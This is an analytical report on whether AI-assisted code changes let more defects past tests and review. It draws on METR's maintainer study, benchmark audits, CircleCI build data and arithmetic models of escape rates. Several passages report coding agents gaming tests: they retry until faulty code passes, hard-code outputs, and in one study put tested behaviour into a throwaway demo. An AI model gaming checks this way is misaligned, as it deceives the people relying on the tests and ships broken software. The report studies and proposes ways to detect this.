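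Reporters are also more likely to cover failures that involve famous companies or AI. A 13-hour problem with a spending tool in one region would probably have gone unreported if an engineer had caused it without AI. Even a complete list of failures couldn't be used to calculate a failure rate without the total number of AI-assisted changes.

Amazon says it has seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it has released no data that outsiders could check, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. The company already reviews its failures through a formal process called Correction of Error. To support its claim, it could publish how many changes its engineers made with and without AI and how many in each group led to an incident, broken down by the size of the change and the importance of the system.

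## Defects that automated checks let through

Companies have published almost no failure rates for AI-assisted changes, but researchers can also study escaped defects by taking changes that passed automated tests and looking for faults the tests missed.

### Passing the tests but not the review

In March, METR (2026) published a study in which four maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to merge them. The changes were written for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in open-source projects. A model gets credit for a task if its change passes the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell the maintainers which changes were AI-written. It concluded that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

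Reviewers also reject some good work, so METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

METR's own averages suggest that "roughly half" is a little high. The models' average test score exceeded their average acceptance rate by 34.9 percentage points before the correction and 24.2 points after it, so the correction added 10.7 points to the acceptance rate. Because the correction divides the acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%, the uncorrected rate must have been about 23% of tasks and the average test score about 58%. On these figures, the maintainers rejected about 61% of the changes that passed the tests, or 42% after the correction. LeadDev's range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model, fits the uncorrected figure.

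The correction also depends on only 47 changes. Given sampling error alone, the true acceptance rate for human changes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected rejection rate between 28% and 51%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

METR does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, because each agent had one attempt and could not respond to feedback, as a human developer normally can. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the problems. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers could not run their projects' automated checks, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the AI-written changes. The corrected gap between test scores and acceptance ranged from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest, so the result depends heavily on the project and its reviewers.

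### Wrong behavior or poor style?

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not solve the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some were merely poor in quality, such as being wordy or ignoring the project's standards. Poor quality alone is not a defect. METR charts the reasons for each model but gives no overall count of rejections for wrong behavior. METR also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but that maintainers found more functional problems in the changes that passed. With Claude 4 Opus, many changes that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems.

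In a smaller study from August 2025, METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the projects in its slowdown trial. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of those four had missing or incorrect core functionality. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, so a developer who later broke the new feature might get no warning. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the whole task.

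Four changes are far too few to estimate a rate. Larger audits have used extra tests instead of reviewers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes one such audit, PatchDiff, of 877 AI-written fixes that had passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. Running all of the projects' own tests, instead of only the benchmark's selection, exposed 68 incorrect fixes, or 7.8%. Automatically generated tests flagged 260 fixes whose behavior differed suspiciously from that of the human-written fixes.

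A fix can behave differently from the human one and still be correct, because there may be more than one acceptable way to handle an unusual input. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious fixes by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. If the sample was typical, between 74 and 246 of the 260 suspicious fixes were wrong, which is 8% to 28% of all the fixes that had passed. The range is wide because nobody had specified what the software should do in most of the disputed cases.

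*SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a figure near the top of that range. An automated auditor overturned 26.8% of the AI-written fixes that had passed every test. It did this by writing new tests that the human fix passed and the AI-written fix failed. Some of these failures may also reflect harmless differences. In *SWE-ABS* (2026), researchers strengthened the benchmark's tests and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks were too strict because they demanded details specific to the human fix. Of the 100 AI-written fixes they examined that passed the old tests but failed the new ones, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

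Together, these audits suggest that fixes passing a benchmark's tests often behave incorrectly, though less often than METR's rejection rate might imply. They don't measure the defect rate at companies, whose tests may be better or worse than the benchmark's.

### Newer models

The closest thing to a repeat of METR's study is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues built its 150 tasks with maintainers of 36 open-source projects (*Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). For each task, the maintainer listed the flaws that would block a merge. A solution with any of these flaws scores zero, and other solutions earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

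These scores can't be used to update METR's figure of "roughly half" because Lu and colleagues do not report how many solutions passed the tests but failed for other reasons. Some of the flaws that block a merge don't affect the program's behavior. In one task, Opus 4.8 printed the first line of a long warning with the new function it had been asked to write, and the remaining lines with the old method. Users would see the same message either way, but the maintainer would not merge the change because a later edit to the new function could split the message in two.

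Newer models have been tested on a revised version that gives no credit to agents that look up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. In September, Cognition's *GPT-6 Astra is now available in Devin* (2026) placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within 0.4 points of the leader, Anthropic's Fable 5. This comparison does not show how many of the models' test-passing changes a maintainer would reject. METR's figure is about a year out of date, and the current one could be much lower.

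### How many faults escape

The number of faults that reach users depends on how many changes a team makes, how many of them are faulty, and what share of the faults each check catches:

escaped defects = changes × fault rate × (1 − share tests catch) × (1 − share review catches)

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes and 10% of them are faulty. Tests catch 80 of the 100 faulty changes, reviewers catch half of the remaining 20, and 10 reach production. The team then adopts an AI tool and makes 1,500 changes. The share of faulty changes and the share that tests catch stay the same, but reviewers have more to read and now catch only 30% of the faults that reach them. Of the 150 faulty changes, 30 get past the tests and 21 reach production. Escaped defects have more than doubled, and the escape rate (the share of changes that carry a defect into production) has risen from 1.0% to 1.4%.

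The table varies the fault rate. In every case, tests catch 80% of faulty changes.

| Invented case | Changes | Faulty | Get past tests | Review catches | Escape | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 20 | 50% | 10 | 1.0% |
| More changes, weaker review | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 30 | 30% | 21 | 1.4% |
| The same, with better code | 1,500 | 105 (7%) | 21 | 30% | about 15 | 1.0% |
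| The same, with worse code | 1,500 | 225 (15%) | 45 | 30% | about 32 | 2.1% |
| Worse code only | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 28 | 50% | 14 | 1.4% |

To make up for the weaker review, the AI tool would have to cut the fault rate from 10% to about 7%. Even then, users would encounter more defects than before, because the team ships more changes. The fault rate would have to fall below 5% to keep the number of escaped defects at 10.

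Weaker review and worse code can produce the same escape rate of 1.4%, but tests still stop 8% of changes if only review gets weaker, compared with 11.2% if the code gets worse. A company that kept its tests the same could use the share of changes its tests stopped to find out which problem it had.

Review's catch rate can fall from 50% to 30% without any reviewer becoming less careful. If reviewers catch half of the faults in the changes they read, but 40% of changes merge unread, review catches 30% of faults overall. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites earlier research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. If the same share of changes merged unread, review would catch about 19% of faults, but developers may have read some of those pull requests without leaving a record.

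### Retrying until the tests pass

The calculation so far assumes that a faulty change is dealt with once a test catches it. But a coding agent usually responds to a failed test by editing the code and rerunning the test, and sometimes the edit passes the test without removing the fault. For example, if a test expects a $5 discount on a $50 order, an agent could pass it by giving every order a $5 discount.

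In the earlier example of the team with 1,000 changes, 80 fail the tests. Suppose the agent properly repairs 60 of them on its first retry. The other 20 are harder, and each retry on one of them has a 5% chance of removing the fault, a 20% chance of passing the test with the fault still in place, and a 75% chance of failing again. If the agent retries until every change passes, four-fifths of the 20 (0.20 ÷ 0.25), or 16, end up with a hidden fault. With the 20 faulty changes that the tests missed, 36 now reach review, and 18 escape instead of 10. For the team with 1,500 changes and weaker review, escaped defects rise from 21 to about 38.

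All the changes now pass their tests, so the test results look better than before. If the agent had stopped after one retry, it would have hidden only 4 faults and left 15 changes failing. A person could then have repaired those 15, reducing the number of escaped defects to 12.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in an experiment with short programming exercises. They had models generate solutions until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked it with a much larger set. The more attempts a model needed, the more likely the passing solution was to be wrong, because models solved the easy exercises early and the hard ones remained. One wrong solution, meant to pick out the positive numbers in a list, turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the basic tests used only whole numbers. If a wrong solution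 did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for the four models they compared.

The models tested made each attempt from scratch, while an agent can use the error message from one attempt in the next. The models are also old. Weaker models produced wrong-but-passing solutions more often than stronger ones, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) replicated this result, so better models should reduce the problem.

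More recent experiments suggest that coding agents still produce defects that automated checks miss. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built software features in stages and could write their own tests, while researchers graded each stage with hidden ones. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will probably write the same misunderstanding into its tests, so its tests add little protection against such faults.

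Giving agents better tests can lead them to pass the tests without building the software requested. *Building to the Test* (2026) asked agents to write a software library and let some of them use the grading tests as they worked. Those agents passed by putting the tested behavior into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing. Teams can reduce this risk by hiding some tests from the agent.

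### Builds that fail more often

If AI tools produce more faulty changes, automated checks should fail more often, and for a while they did. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (February 2026) reports that 70.8% of automated runs on customers' main branches succeeded during 28 days in September 2025, the lowest rate in over five years. A main branch is the shared version of the code that a team releases from.

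The rate has since risen. In a follow-up report in July, CircleCI put it at 76.7% for March 2026, compared with the mid-80s in 2023 and 2024. A little of the rise could be due to CircleCI lowering the minimum number of runs a process needed in the period to be included, from five to four. Confident Commit's figures for August 2026 also show a recovery. CircleCI (2020) found a median success rate of 80% before AI agents existed, so the March 2026 figure is not far below what was once typical.

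CircleCI interpreted the drop to 70.8% as a sign that code quality was starting to suffer, though it acknowledged that failures are not always bad. In the hypothetical cases below, a team's success rate falls from 85% to 70.8% for one of three reasons.

| Invented case, per 1,000 runs | Runs with a fault | Failed runs | Faults that get past the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 150 | 150 |
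| Better tests, same code | 300 | 292 | 8 |
| More false alarms, same code | 300 | 292 | 150 |
| Worse code, same tests | 584 | 292 | 292 |

With the same fall in the success rate, missed faults could have nearly disappeared, stayed the same, or almost doubled. To tell these cases apart, CircleCI would need to know which failures were real and what happened to the changes that passed.

The recovery is just as hard to interpret. CircleCI recommends that agents run quick checks before they submit code, and sells a product for this. If more agents do so, fewer failures will appear in CircleCI's data, whether the agents have removed the faults or only satisfied the tests. Main-branch runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to a new change. At the 20 organizations with the most main-branch runs, about a third of automated runs started on a schedule or for some reason other than a developer submitting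 code.

The runs also vary in how much they check. Bowley notes in *More code, less delivery* that the average run for the top 5% of teams in the February report lasted six seconds, which leaves little time to build and test a program. CircleCI describes those teams as shipping faster and more reliably than ever, but a successful run that short is weak evidence that the code works.

### Does lower stability mean weaker checks?

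DORA's surveys link heavier AI use with less stable releases. Tests and review may be catching a smaller share of faults, or the same share of a larger number. Every escaped defect, including Spotify's failed dependency upgrade, got past these checks, but that doesn't show that the checks have become less effective. In the "worse code only" case above, the escape rate rises by 40% even though tests and review are as effective as before.

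Larger releases can also look like weaker checks, because both raise the share of releases that contain a defect. If the escape rate rises from 1.0% to 1.4%, that share rises from 9.6% to 13.2% for releases of ten changes. A team whose escape rate stays at 1.0% would reach 13.1% by putting 14 changes in each release.

Another possibility is that AI makes repairs cheaper. Fixes for old bugs count toward DORA's rework rate, so a team that uses agents to clear a backlog of them might look less stable while its software improves. Each explanation should leave its own pattern in a company's records:

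| Explanation for lower stability | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Larger releases | More changes per release, same escape rate per change |
| More faults in the code | More changes fail their first test run |
| Overloaded reviewers | More unread changes, or fewer faults found per faulty change |
| Retries that hide faults | More escaped defects among changes that needed many retries |
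| More repair of old bugs | Many unplanned fixes to code that predates the AI tool |
| Causes outside the code | More failures from lost capacity, wrong permissions or outside services |
| Better monitoring | More minor incidents logged, no rise in severe ones |
| Troubled teams adopting AI | Stability was already falling before adoption |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once. Faros found more changes merging without review, and the average change has grown, which gives some independent support to the idea that reviewers are overloaded. There is also some evidence that retries leave hidden faults, since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent's change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix after merging. But difficult tasks also take more commits, and they would probably need more fixes even if retries left no hidden faults.

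The benchmark audits show that tests often have gaps, as developers suspected long before AI, but not that the gaps have widened since teams adopted AI tools. A company whose delivery has become less stable therefore has good reason to examine its checks, but it can't assume that gaps in them caused the decline.

### Measuring the escape rate directly

The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues comes closest to measuring an escape rate in public code. They followed merged changes in popular open-source projects for 30 days and looked for later changes that fixed problems the merged ones had introduced. A language model made most of these judgments, and a human reviewer who checked a sample of the fixes it identified agreed with 90% of them. Using data up to June 2025, they found such a fix for 3.68% of agents' changes and 2.34% of people's. Within the same project, the odds of a fix were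 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

This finding conflicts with that of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who found that agents' changes were no more likely to introduce bugs than human ones. Both studies used AIDev, the collection of agent pull requests, but they selected different projects and identified faults differently. The newer study compares changes within each project, which removes one source of bias, but it does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

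It may also reflect different ways of working. When an agent's change was later fixed, the same agent made the fix 69.6% of the time. A developer who works with an agent might merge its first version and have it correct the problem the next day, while someone writing by hand might correct the problem before merging. About half of the fixes came within a week, possibly before a release, so users may never have encountered many of these faults.

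A company can do better because it knows what it released and what went wrong. It would need to record:

- whether an AI tool wrote or edited each change, ideally logged by the tool itself
- the result of the first test run, and the number of retries before the change passed
- whether a person reviewed the change, and which faults they found
- the release in which the change reached production
- for each defect found in production, how serious it was and which change introduced it.

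The escape rate is the share of released changes that introduced a production defect, with every change followed for the same length of time. Recording which changes involved AI is harder than it seems. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that the name on a pull request does not identify agents that work under a developer's account, and recommends that toolmakers add a machine-readable record of AI involvement.

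These records still miss defects that nobody has found. To estimate how many there are, a company could take random samples of AI-assisted and other changes from the same release and have engineers search both equally hard, without knowing which changes were AI-assisted. PatchDiff's 51 undecided cases suggest that the engineers would often disagree about what counts as a fault, so the company should report doubtful cases separately.

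A team could also test the checks themselves by planting known faults in copies of real changes. If tests and reviewers together caught 90 of 100 planted faults last year and catch 80 this year, the checks have become weaker, regardless of how the code has changed. Checking tests that agents write takes even less work. FrontierCode does this by running them on the old code, where a test for a bug fix should fail because the bug is still present. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software and found that in 17 of 28 merged fixes, the new tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix had worked.

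Escaped defects are so rare that a company would need about 12,000 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between escape rates of 1.0% and 1.4%. A large company could collect that many within months, but a small team would have to pool its records with others or rely on planted faults.
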